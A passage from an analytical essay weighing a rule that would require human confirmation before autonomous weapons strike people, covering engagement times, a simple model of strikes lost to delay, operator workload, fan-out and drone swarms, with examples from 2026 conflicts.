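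| Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles against incoming shells and rockets | No |
| Software selects and attacks with nobody involved after activation | Nowhere, unless limits of space and time are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the targets | No |

In most places this is stricter than a confirmation rule. An operator who only approves what the software has picked would satisfy the rule but not the default, which requires a person to choose. A weapon needs control nearer the top of the table if its behaviour is harder to predict, for example because it waits over an area for targets, learns in use, or operates in a swarm.

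Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise advance approval as too permissive. They associate it with the Dutch government, which called it control in the "wider loop" and placed the human decision at the planning stage. They accept that advance approval can work for targets that planners know about and can map, such as a fixed radar. It helps little with targets of opportunity, which nobody has identified when the mission begins. Most soldiers moving about a battlefield are targets of opportunity.

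Their main example is the Brimstone, a British missile that could search a "kill box", an area marked out by its operator, and attack what it found there. An early version worked only in this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for laser guidance so that a person could select the target. British forces evidently thought human selection was worth adding for a war fought among civilians. The episode is weaker evidence of what they would want in a battle between armoured divisions.

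### The open battlefield and the crowded street

Supporters of strike-by-strike approval say that advance approval leaves the most important part of the decision to a machine. A commander decides that some people in an area may die, and the weapon selects which ones. Human Rights Watch insists on control over individual attacks for this reason. It argues that whether a strike does excessive harm to civilians depends on conditions at the time, and that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack.

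Existing law may already favour a human check where one is possible. The ICRC points out that attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. If using another weapon would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike, the law may require it. An army with a working link and a free operator could find it hard to justify letting a drone strike without human approval. The argument is much weaker once jamming has cut the link, because human intervention is no longer feasible.

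Opponents of a uniform rule object that it applies the same requirement to an open battlefield as to a crowded street. In a market, an operator might reject many of a drone's proposed strikes. Along a trench line that civilians left months ago, the operator might approve 99 out of 100, so the army would delay 99 strikes to prevent one mistake. In a 2018 paper quoted by Amoroso and Tamburrini, the United States told the treaty's experts that no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context.

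They agree with that criticism of uniform rules, but their evidence does not count against a rule that covers only strikes on people. The systems they want to protect from excessive restriction are the American Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which all shoot at incoming shells, rockets or missiles. They still want a human to approve each attack on people, even in unpopulated areas. Their example is a South Korean sentry robot on the edge of the Demilitarized Zone, which can reportedly fire by itself, although the army does not seem to have used that mode. They say someone must still check whether the person in view is wounded or surrendering.

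Even when no civilians are present, every battle involves people whom it is illegal to attack, mostly soldiers who are wounded or surrendering during or just after an assault. The operator who approved 99 proposals out of 100 in the morning might approve far fewer by the afternoon. The complaint about crowded streets is therefore strongest for the opening minutes of an attack on alert, armed troops, and weakens as the fighting goes on.

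### Possible exceptions

A confirmation rule could include exceptions for self-defence, for groups and for areas without civilians. Each would give objectors some of what they want.

An exception for self-defence would let a weapon fire without approval at people attacking the place or vehicle it guards. This would answer much of the objection about speed, because it would cover the forty raiders who rush a base at night and the gunman who steps out of a doorway. It would do little about jamming but would rarely need to, because a gun on a base can be connected to its operator by cable. The exception is easy to define for a fixed gun covering a fenced perimeter. It is harder to define for a robot escorting a patrol, which could fire in self-defence wherever the patrol went, including in the enemy's town. The law of war doesn't help to separate defence from offence, since it defines attacks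 as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence", and a raider who drops his weapon at the fence has the same protection as a soldier who surrenders in his own trench. A workable exception would probably be limited to fixed sites with a supervisor present.

Group approval would mainly answer the objection about numbers. In the earlier example, approving strikes on 300 soldiers one by one within a minute took 50 operators. If the soldiers are in groups of ten and an operator needs 20 seconds to check each group, ten operators are enough. Group approval would also help against jamming, because drones could finish attacking an approved group after losing contact. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the principle for a salvo of missiles fired at one specific line of tanks, where the missiles only divide the targets among themselves.

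Groups do not stay together, however. Tan imagines a swarm sent after a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, and asks whether the drones may then search the area for tanks that seem to have belonged to it. Infantry scatter faster than tanks and are harder to tell apart. Approval to strike a group of people would have to lapse whenever the drones lost track of the individuals the operator had seen. The operator would also have to be able to exclude someone, such as a medic or a prisoner walking with the group.

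An exception for areas without civilians would restore the most military effectiveness. Drones could hunt soldiers along an emptied stretch of front without a communications link or an operator, which would address the objections about speed, numbers and jamming. But the exception would in effect bring back advance approval, and it might cover most of the fighting in a war between armies along a depopulated front. Amoroso and Tamburrini's version, in which a person still approves each target, gives objectors almost nothing, because a confirmation rule already allows this.

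Article 36 also worries that once an army has declared an area empty, anyone found inside may have to show that he is not a target. But the law requires the attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. A farmer who came back for his animals would have no way to show a drone that he was a civilian.

Human Rights Watch opposes exceptions of this kind because armies tend to go beyond them. It recalls that defenders of cluster munitions used to argue that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert, and that armies then used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This precedent counts most heavily against the exception for empty areas, because a drone that can search a desert for people can also search a town, and only an order would keep it out. Group approval carries less of this risk because it needs drones that can follow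 people an operator has already picked out, and an army could build those without the ability to search for others.

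## How much time attacks on people leave for a decision

An exception for self-defence or empty areas would matter little if operators could nearly always approve a strike on a person before the chance passed. Defenders of a confirmation rule think operators usually could, because people move slowly compared with missiles. Whether operators have enough time depends on the engagement window, the period in which a strike is possible. It might be days for a general living in a known house and two seconds for a gunman in a doorway.

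### Automatic defences shoot at objects

Almost everyone accepts that supervised missile and rocket defences have to fire without waiting for a person. Scharre and Horowitz write in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that an operator who had to approve each shot could not defend a ship or base effectively. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, found automatic or semi-automatic air defences in at least 89 countries.

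The fastest of these weapons are the active protection systems on tanks, which detect an incoming rocket or missile and fire at it just before it hits. According to SIPRI, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from 10 metres. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button in response to a signal, so there is no time for approval or even for useful supervision. Air defence is slower but still leaves too little time for approval. The British Rapier missile took six seconds from detection to launch, and a 15-second confirmation delay would have more than tripled that.

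These weapons select targets by how they move. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships, fires only at objects that are approaching on course to hit the defended point and within a set range of speeds. Someone on foot would normally be far too slow to be targeted. Scharre and Horowitz write that the defences they surveyed target missiles, rockets and aircraft, never people. A participant at the expert meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) made the same point about the missile and rocket defences discussed there, including Israel's Iron Dome. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, likewise describes the sensor-triggered weapons that armies have used so far as mostly defensive, often fixed in place and limited in what they can target.

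Even against aircraft and missiles, operators often approve the launch when they have time. According to SIPRI, crews can set air defences either to require approval of every launch or to fire on their own under human supervision. With longer-range systems such as the Patriot, the choice depends partly on how imminent the threat is. American crews use the fully automatic mode of the Aegis system only to defend their own ship against cruise missiles.

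So armies give up human approval when time is short, and opponents of a confirmation requirement can reasonably extend that to attacks on people. They may argue that if automatic fire is justified against a missile that leaves two seconds to respond, it is also justified against a gunman who leaves two seconds. How much this argument matters depends on how many attacks on people leave so little time.

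### From planned strikes to close combat

No army has published data on how long human targets stay exposed to its weapons, so estimates have to start from weapon specifications and how fast people move.

Planned strikes on known individuals leave the most time. American and Israeli forces killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, within 24 hours of opening their war on 28 February 2026 (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Planners can study such a target long before the attack, and a government is very unlikely to leave the decision to kill a head of state to software. The last step may still be hurried, for instance if the target walks out to a car, but by then the operator knows who the target is and only has to confirm that the right person is still in view.

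Drones watching a position usually leave minutes for a decision. The 2016 expert meeting discussed the Hero 30, a small munition for use against people that circles until its operator picks a target. It can fly for 30 minutes. If soldiers are going to stay in a trench all afternoon, the drone's battery limits how long the operator has to strike them, and a 20-second confirmation delay takes about 1% of a full flight. The drone may spend most of that flight getting there, but even with five minutes left, the delay takes only 7% of the remaining time. Another drone can also take over watching the trench.

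Soldiers moving between cover are much harder to catch. A soldier running at four metres a second crosses a 20-metre gap in five seconds and a 100-metre field in 25. In the earlier example, an attack took 12 seconds, and confirmation raised that to 27. The drone would miss the soldier in the gap with or without confirmation, but would hit the one in the field only without it. The speed objection is strongest for fields about that wide, and there are no public data on how often drones catch soldiers in them.

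An operator can recover some of this time by deciding earlier. Suppose a drone has followed an armed soldier to the edge of the field and the operator has recognised him as an enemy. The operator can approve the strike while the soldier is still crouching behind the last tree, and the drone can attack as soon as he breaks cover. This works only if the drone keeps track of him and he does nothing in the meantime to surrender. It doesn't help with someone who appears without warning.

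Ambushes and close combat leave the least time. A speaker at the expert meeting recalled the battle of Fallujah in 2004, in which US Marines had a split second to tell civilians from combatants. No operator watching a video feed could decide that quickly. But the speaker also observed that a machine could wait longer than a soldier for signs of who someone was. A soldier has to fire before the enemy does, but an army can accept losing a robot that enters a room alone, so there is more time to decide whether to fire, provided the enemy stays in the room.

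That advantage disappears when the robot is protecting people, as with the patrol and the gunman in the doorway. The soldiers can still shoot, because a confirmation rule applies to autonomous weapons and not to their own rifles. They lose only the extra protection of a robot that could have fired before they did. Someone may occasionally die as a result, though confirmation may also save a life by preventing friendly fire.

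### Sentry guns and their buyers

Sentry guns are the closest equivalent to missile defence among weapons aimed at people. They are gun turrets that detect anyone who approaches a border or perimeter and, in some designs, could fire without an operator. SIPRI found only three models, two from South Korea and one from Israel.

Operators of these guns usually have plenty of warning. The newest of the three, the Super aEgis II made by the South Korean firm DODAAM, can reportedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. An attacker running at three metres a second would need ten minutes to get from 2.2 kilometres to 400 metres, where rifle fire starts to be a serious danger. Starting from 3 kilometres in daylight, the attacker would need about 14 minutes. An operator facing the forty raiders who rush a base at night would therefore have time to look, call a supervisor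 and shout a warning before firing.

But this assumes open ground. If the raiders crawl along a ditch and emerge 100 metres from the fence, they reach it in about half a minute. An enemy with a guided anti-tank missile does not need to come near the fence. In both cases the range of the gun's camera is a poor guide to the time available, and a planner would have to work from the actual terrain.

There is better documentation of what makers and buyers did with these guns than of how much time an attack leaves for a decision. Israel used its model, the Sentry Tech, along the border with Gaza. According to the ICRC, the speaker who described it said that software alerts an operator in a distant control station, who decides whether to fire the gun from there. The speaker added that the gun had only ever been used that way.

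Sources disagree about South Korea's older gun, Samsung's SGR-A1. Scharre and Horowitz cite some that say it could attack people by itself under supervision and others that say a person had to authorise the shot. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Samsung insisted in 2007 that someone had to turn a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Lawfare remains sceptical because neither Samsung nor the South Korean government could have admitted to an automatic mode if there had been one. SIPRI accepts that the gun only alerted its operators, and reports that it needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Contrary to many reports, the gun never guarded the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. The army tried it in Afghanistan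 and Iraq instead.

The Super aEgis II gives clearer evidence, because it could certainly fire by itself. DODAAM originally designed it to detect people, question them, warn them and shoot them without human help. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then offered three modes, in which a person approves each shot, supervises the gun or has no part in its operation. In the first mode, the operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives the order to fire. According to DODAAM, every user had chosen that mode.

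These buyers turned down faster guns, which supports the view that requiring approval does little to reduce effectiveness at a fixed perimeter. But there were only a few buyers, and the account comes from the manufacturer. The gun reportedly guarded air bases and other important sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. At a base that nobody is attacking, shooting a lost worker is a much greater worry than firing too late.

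The buyers also kept the automatic mode, which they could switch on in a war. A confirmation rule would forbid them to use it against people, and accepting that is a much larger commitment than choosing to require approval in peacetime. Armies at war may choose differently, and the evidence on sentry guns is almost ten years old. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's record of a September 2026 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, includes a New York Times article from August about a fully AI-guided drone that killed three Ukrainians.

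### What a delay costs

A simple model shows how much the length of the window matters. Suppose that a soldier in view of a drone has the same chance of disappearing in each second, however long he has already been visible. Engagement windows then follow an exponential distribution, and the share lasting longer than *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* now stands for the average window in seconds.

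An attack that takes time *T* arrives soon enough in a share e^(−*T*/*m*) of cases. With a confirmation delay *C*, the share falls to e^(−(*T*+*C*)/*m*). Dividing the second by the first leaves e^(−*C*/*m*), so the proportion of otherwise successful strikes that the delay loses is

1 − e^(−*C*/*m*).

The formula now depends only on the delay and the average window, not on how long the attack takes. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any war.

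| Average window | Strikes lost to a 5-second delay | To a 20-second delay | To a 60-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 39% | 86% | over 99% |
| 30 seconds | 15% | 49% | 86% |
| 5 minutes | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% |

In this table, an army that delays 20 seconds loses 6% of its strikes on soldiers in a trench and half of its strikes on soldiers dashing between houses. Each side in the debate could therefore cite an accurate figure that supports it, but the loss for an army as a whole depends on what share of its strikes are of each kind.

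Suppose that 90 of every 100 strikes that would succeed without confirmation come from the five-minute group and ten from the 30-second group. The delay then loses about 11 strikes, almost half of them from the 30-second group. If the two groups are equal in size, the delay loses about 28. Putting the average window for two equal groups, 165 seconds, into the formula gives a loss of only 11%. An army that knew only that its targets stayed in view for nearly three minutes on average could therefore badly underestimate how many successful strikes it would lose by requiring confirmation.

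The table also shows that with an average window of 30 seconds, cutting the delay from 20 seconds to five reduces the loss from 49% to 15%. Better screens and an operator who is already watching could achieve some of that reduction. But an operator who approves in five seconds may not be checking much, so some of the reduction could come from weakening the protection the rule is supposed to provide.

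The model is crude because it assumes that a person's chance of disappearing is constant. Someone crossing a field of known width will almost certainly be visible until he reaches the other side, so a delay either makes no difference or loses the strike completely. Like the earlier inequality, the formula ignores any overlap between the delay and the drone's approach.

It also counts every lost strike equally, which probably favours the rule's defenders, because some of the strikes that leave the least time for a decision are against people who are about to shoot.

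To replace these invented figures with real ones, an army would need to record when its sensors first detected each person, when the operator approved the strike and when the person was no longer exposed. Drone video could supply much of this. The army would have to include the people it failed to hit, because a record of successful strikes covers only people who stayed exposed long enough to be hit. Without such data, nobody can say with confidence whether a 20-second delay would prevent 5% or 40% of a particular army's strikes on people.

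### Do small delays add up?

Objectors can accept that the loss per strike is small and still argue that it becomes serious over a campaign. In the American campaign against Iran, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, an American air force officer. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole period. If delays lost 6% of 13,000 strikes, that would be roughly 800 strikes.

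The figure of 800 would be misleading for Iran because many of the targets could not move. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) gives an airfield as an example of a target that AI helped find and choose. The published totals do not separate people from objects, and a rule requiring confirmation of strikes on people would not apply to airfields. Such a rule would be a greater concern for an army attacking infantry at the same rate.

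A soldier who escapes one strike because of the confirmation delay may still be hit later. Suppose a drone that needs no confirmation has an 80% chance of hitting a soldier each time he crosses a gap, and confirmation reduces this to 41%, in line with the 49% loss in the table. If he has to cross three times, the chance of hitting him at least once is 99% without confirmation and 80% with it. Confirmation therefore reduces the chance of a hit by about a fifth over three crossings, compared with about half over one. But he stays alive for longer and may kill someone in the meantime. He may also learn that short dashes are safe and start making shorter ones, which would reduce the average window and cause the delay to prevent a larger share of strikes.

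Reviewing targets takes a modest amount of working time. Spending 20 extra seconds on each of 13,000 targets adds about 72 hours of work, or just under two hours a day over 38 days. Spending ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take about seven reviewers working around the clock. Reviewers can work in parallel, so one review delays another only when too many targets appear at once for the operators to keep up.

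Delays add up when each strike has to wait for the one before. For example, a unit clearing a long trench with drones might be unable to move its soldiers forward until the next stretch is safe. Thirty approvals of 20 seconds each would add ten minutes, which the defenders could use to bring up reserves. Attacks of this kind are a better argument against requiring human confirmation than the total number of strikes in a campaign.

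A high rate of strikes also doesn't guarantee a better result. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said they achieved their military objectives in under 40 days. But O'Connor reports that nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and effectively blocking the Strait of Hormuz. By July, according to sources he cites, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, a shortage that faster approval would not have fixed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in the same article, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

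### Finding targets faster and firing faster

A second objection is that once software can find and identify a target in seconds, the human becomes the slowest step in the attack. Cooper has said that AI helped reduce some processes in the Iran campaign from hours or days to seconds. The main system, Palantir's Maven, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. It used Anthropic's Claude, even while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

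Software that finds targets faster can make human approval the slowest step in a strike, even though the whole process takes less time than before. Suppose that finding a target used to take ten minutes and approving it took 20 seconds, or 3% of the total. If software cuts the search to five seconds, approval takes up 80% of the total, and an impatient commander will want to remove it. But the total has fallen from 620 seconds to 25. A soldier who stays in view for five minutes will not escape the new process, even with confirmation, although he would have escaped the old one if no confirmation had been required.

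Human confirmation can therefore be the slowest step in a strike and still be fast enough. Better software on the attacker's side doesn't shorten the time the enemy is exposed, and finding the target sooner leaves more of that time for a human decision. Scharre made a similar argument about nuclear warning in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that automation could give more time to the people who have to decide. One of the largest time savings in Iran was also unrelated to approving strikes. The Washington Institute reports that AI cut the time needed to get intelligence into American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made crews safer from Iranian threats.

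Armies may use the time they save to make more strikes instead of checking each one. Feldstein told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. The opening bombardment of Iran hit a girls' school in Minab, though whether a human check prevents such errors is a separate question from speed. The hurry seems to have come largely from the attackers' own schedule. Surprise gave them a good reason to strike many places on the first day, before leaders could hide and mobile launchers could move, but they could have reviewed many of those places before the war started.

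Witnesses at the hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 saw speed as a risk, whereas the Pentagon's 2023 plan for adopting AI had called for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" (a kill chain is the steps from finding a target to hitting it). The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the commission that AI in Ukraine had cut decisions from hours to minutes, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). She said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," and doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time to stop it.

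Mysyshyn's testimony weakens the claim that people cannot keep up, because decisions that take minutes still leave room for a 20-second confirmation. It also poses a problem for defenders of a confirmation rule, because if 20 seconds is too short to notice a mistake, the confirmation in the table may protect very few people. A serious check might take a minute or more, and with an average window of five minutes, a one-minute check would raise the loss from 6% to 18%. Defenders of the rule therefore need to assume the same length of check when they estimate the loss and the benefits.

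The objection to requiring confirmation is stronger when the time available depends on how quickly the enemy can strike. If both armies find targets faster, the time before an enemy strikes back gets shorter, and a delay that was once harmless may become dangerous. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that missile defence is a "very narrow domain" of machine control today, but he expects that domain to grow over several decades until thousands of drones on each side respond to one another too quickly for people to take part. He expects strong competitive pressure to remove humans from at least some decisions.

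Much of that acceleration would be in fights between machines, which a confirmation rule doesn't cover. The rule also doesn't cover many of the targets that armies most urgently need to hit, such as missile launchers and guns that fire and then drive away. A soldier will still take about 25 seconds to cross a 100-metre field, but he may be able to do more harm in that time if he is carrying the controls of a drone that has already found its target.

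## Swarms and saturation attacks

An operator who has time to check one soldier may not have time to check sixty who appear together. People who raise this objection usually have drone swarms in mind, and the rule's effect depends on which side has the swarm. Guards at a base under attack by 200 drones are shooting at machines, so the rule would still let their guns fire automatically. If an army sends 200 drones to attack infantry, the rule covers every strike. It also covers a defender's automatic guns when they fire at massed infantry.

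### Shooting down drones

Armed forces are buying a lot of equipment to defend against attacks like the one on a sleeping base that Emil Michael described. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a robotic mount that detects and tracks drones and aims a machine gun at them. According to Sampson's *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026), the Army and Navy already use it, and the Marines will add it to a two-vehicle anti-drone system that relies heavily on electronic warfare. The Marines have also ordered more portable anti-drone sights (sUAS News, *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract for SMASH 2000LE*, 2026) and are buying a system that attacks drones electronically for their amphibious vehicles (DefenseScoop, *Marine Corps awards Anduril nearly $16M for Pulsar-Lite EW system*, 2026).

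The difficulty Sampson describes is mostly cost. Iran's Shahed drones can cost about $35,000 each, while some of the interceptor missiles that American forces fire at them cost about $4 million. Lockheed Martin has announced a Patriot interceptor at less than half the price of other multimillion-dollar missiles, and Allen Control Systems, which makes the Bullfrog, claims it can destroy drones for as little as $10 each.

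The Bullfrog's maker says an operator must approve each shot, even at a drone, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026). That is more human control than a rule covering only strikes on people would require. The gun has an effective range of 800 metres, which a drone flying at 50 metres a second crosses in 16 seconds. If eight drones arrive together, the operator has two seconds for each. The Marines would have a good reason to drop the approval step in such an attack, and the rule would let them.

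A gun that fires automatically at drones would need some way to avoid firing automatically at people. TechSpot reports that the company's footage shows the Bullfrog switching from targets in the air to targets on the ground, with no visible software protection against selecting a person. One solution would be to let the gun fire by itself only at airborne objects moving above a set speed, much as the Phalanx gun on warships already does. This would make the gun only slightly less effective against drones, though it would have to wait for an operator's approval if its software could not identify a target.

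Automatic fire at drones also helps defend against attacks that combine drones and infantry. If forty raiders and forty drones approach a base together, the guns can handle the drones without an operator, so the operators can give all their attention to the raiders.

### How many operators an attack needs

When the targets are people, the number of operators depends on how quickly possible targets appear and how long each decision takes:

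operators ≥ targets per second × seconds per decision.

Suppose a swarm's cameras pick out 60 people who may be enemy soldiers, and an operator takes 20 seconds to decide whether to confirm each strike. The decisions take 1,200 seconds in total. Two operators can keep up if the 60 people appear evenly over ten minutes, but the army needs 40 operators if they all appear within 30 seconds.

| Time over which 60 targets appear | Operators at 10 seconds per decision | At 20 seconds | At 60 seconds |
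|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 minutes | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 40 | 120 |

These figures can be too low, because they assume that targets appear at regular intervals and that operators never pause. Two operators who receive a new target every ten seconds have no spare time. If three soldiers appear together, one soldier has to wait, and so does everyone who appears afterwards. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed much worse. On that basis, the ten-minute case needs three operators.

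The figures can also be much too high, because operators can review a target later if it stays in view. If the 60 soldiers appear within 30 seconds but each remains exposed for five minutes, four operators can review all of them in time. A sudden rush of targets is therefore a serious problem only if the targets also disappear quickly or are about to shoot.

A force benefits from getting 60 approvals in 30 seconds only if it can make 60 strikes in about that time. A machine gun engages one person at a time. If it needs five seconds for each person and an operator needs 20 seconds for each decision, four operators can keep it firing continuously by checking the next few soldiers while it fires at the current one. Single-use drones can all dive at once, so a shortage of operators is much more likely to delay a large swarm than a gun.

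### Fan-out

Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to how long each robot can act by itself and how much of the person's time it takes up. In the version that Cummings and Mitchell use,

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to that level. A drone that searches alone for ten minutes and then needs a 20-second decision has a fan-out (the number of drones one person can handle) of 31. If it finds a possible target every minute, the fan-out falls to four.

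Fan-out is an average, so it can be very misleading during an attack. Drones that set off together may reach the enemy's trench and find targets at the same time. An operator who could manage the 31 drones when they were searching at different times would then have more than ten minutes of decisions to make at once.

Cummings and Mitchell argue that the basic formula overestimates the fan-out even without such a rush, because it omits the time robots spend waiting for a person's attention. They add this waiting time to the interaction time. In the example, a 20-second wait for each 20-second decision would reduce the fan-out from 31 to 16.

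In one experiment, 12 people, most of them serving officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission against enemy air defences and had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. After selecting a drone that needed help, they took an average of 82 seconds to send it new instructions. Most of the time that drones spent waiting for help was due to problems the operator had not noticed, which accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%.

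The 36% figure comes from the most automated version of the simulation, in which the computer fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the shot within 30 seconds. The other versions required the operator to fire. Moving from confirmation to supervision therefore seems to have raised the number of drones a person could handle, but there was still a limit because someone had to notice when the plan was going wrong. However, only three people used each version, and their job also included rerouting aircraft. An operator who only has to answer an alert about a target should miss fewer problems.

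### One person and a hundred robots

Early experiments suggested that one person could handle about a dozen robots at most. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts fan-out research by Olsen and Wood, who found that adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight, but thought the number depended heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by a team from the arms company Northrop Grumman, cites earlier work that put the limit at between eight and twelve.

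OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested much larger numbers of robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied its final field exercise, held in November 2021 at an army training site built to resemble a town. A single "swarm commander" deployed more than 100 drones and ground robots at once. Over about ten days, the researchers estimated the commander's workload with body sensors and asked the commander to rate it.

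The commander completed the missions even though the estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold. Julie Adams said in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that the overload typically lasted three to five minutes.

Supervising the movement of 100 robots is a very different task from approving 100 strikes. The commander chose from a set of prepared "plays", like those in American football, and the software assigned the robots and moved them. Workload rose while the commander was adjusting a play and fell once it was under way. Adams said one person can manage that many vehicles if they can handle surprises themselves and need a human less than once every ten minutes. If each of 100 robots needed one decision every ten minutes, a single operator would have six seconds per decision. At 20 seconds per decision, the job would take four operators,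 even if the decisions were evenly spaced.

In the same exercise, one operator on the Northrop Grumman team controlled 174 robots simultaneously. The operator had help from a commander who planned the mission, a technician who looked after the robots and their network, and another officer who led eight or nine people moving and repairing the vehicles. The robots mostly did reconnaissance, because the ground vehicles could not navigate precisely enough to enter buildings. Printed tags stood in for people, and software could read from each tag whether the person was hostile, friendly or harmless, so no operator had to judge this from a blurred image of someone holding an object.

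*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports a run in which a swarm of 100 robots detected about 600 tagged items in the first 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. If each had needed a 20-second human decision, the team would have needed ten operators instead of one. But the tags also stood for bombs, buildings and harmless objects, which a confirmation rule would not cover. If one in ten had represented a possible human target, one operator would have been just enough on average. The workload therefore depends heavily on how well software can filter out everything except possible human targets before it alerts an operator.

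A sudden increase in the number of drones may itself make people less accurate. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of between four and 24 coloured drones flying across a map. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy fell when the number of drones rose by eight from one clip to the next, and improved when it dropped by eight. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect.

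The participants were not trained operators and did not have to decide whether to attack anyone. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software can do most such monitoring. Still, the result suggests that an operator may need longer for each decision just as a swarm reaches its targets and decisions begin to pile up. If each decision takes 30 seconds instead of 20, deciding on 60 targets within half a minute requires 60 operators instead of 40.

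### How far swarms had got by late 2026

*Від весільного дрона до рою*, a November 2026 opinion piece in LB.ua by the communications team of a Ukrainian-Latvian company, described swarming as the next step for drones. Many so-called swarms are large attacks in which the drones do not cooperate with one another.

Ukraine has begun to use limited group control of drones at the front. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones then fly there without satellite navigation. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of adopting the technology. But in the final minutes of the mission, the operator flies the drones manually, switching from one to another.

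Suppose an attack drone needs two minutes of manual flying at the end of its mission. If software did that flying and a person spent only 20 seconds approving the target, the same operator could handle six times as many drones. An army that still flies its drones by hand can therefore gain most of the benefit of automation while obeying a confirmation rule. The rule would start to limit the army only after the army had automated nearly everything else.

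Other recent attacks had some features of a swarm. In early November, Russian sources reported that 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots had attacked near Lyman, carrying grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons or explosives, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. It is unclear whether the robots coordinated or each had a driver. Russian drones defeated the assault, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026). Axe expects later attempts to do better because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. At that scale, finding a driver for each would be a serious problem.

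Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Drones can do this without cooperating with each other, and none of these cases clearly involves a cooperating swarm that picked out individual people to attack. A confirmation rule would cause the greatest shortage of operators for swarms of that kind. The separate technologies are close enough to that point that the problem deserves a serious answer.

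### Reducing the load

The simplest remedy is to train more operators. This keeps the full check on each strike, but it is expensive if the army needs 40 people for half a minute and two for the rest of the day. Units would rarely all need help at once, so they could share a pool of operators if their communications held up, but an enemy who knew this could attack in several places at the same time. Keeping some operators in reserve may also help. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo combined an experiment with a computer simulation of several people controlling robots together, and found evidence that operators may be more effective when they work below full capacity.

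An attacker can often avoid having to confirm many strikes at once by sending drones in waves. Confirming strikes on 60 targets within 30 seconds takes 40 operators, but two are enough if the drones find the targets over ten minutes. The attacker gives up some surprise, however, because soldiers who see the first drones strike will run for cover. A defender facing an infantry assault can't spread out the confirmations this way because the enemy decides when to attack.

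Either side can also reduce the number of decisions by attacking vehicles before soldiers get out of them. An autonomous strike on a military truck carrying ten soldiers needs no confirmation, while striking the same soldiers after they scatter needs ten. This saves work only against soldiers who travel in vehicles. There is also a risk, as with utility trucks, that the passengers are civilians.

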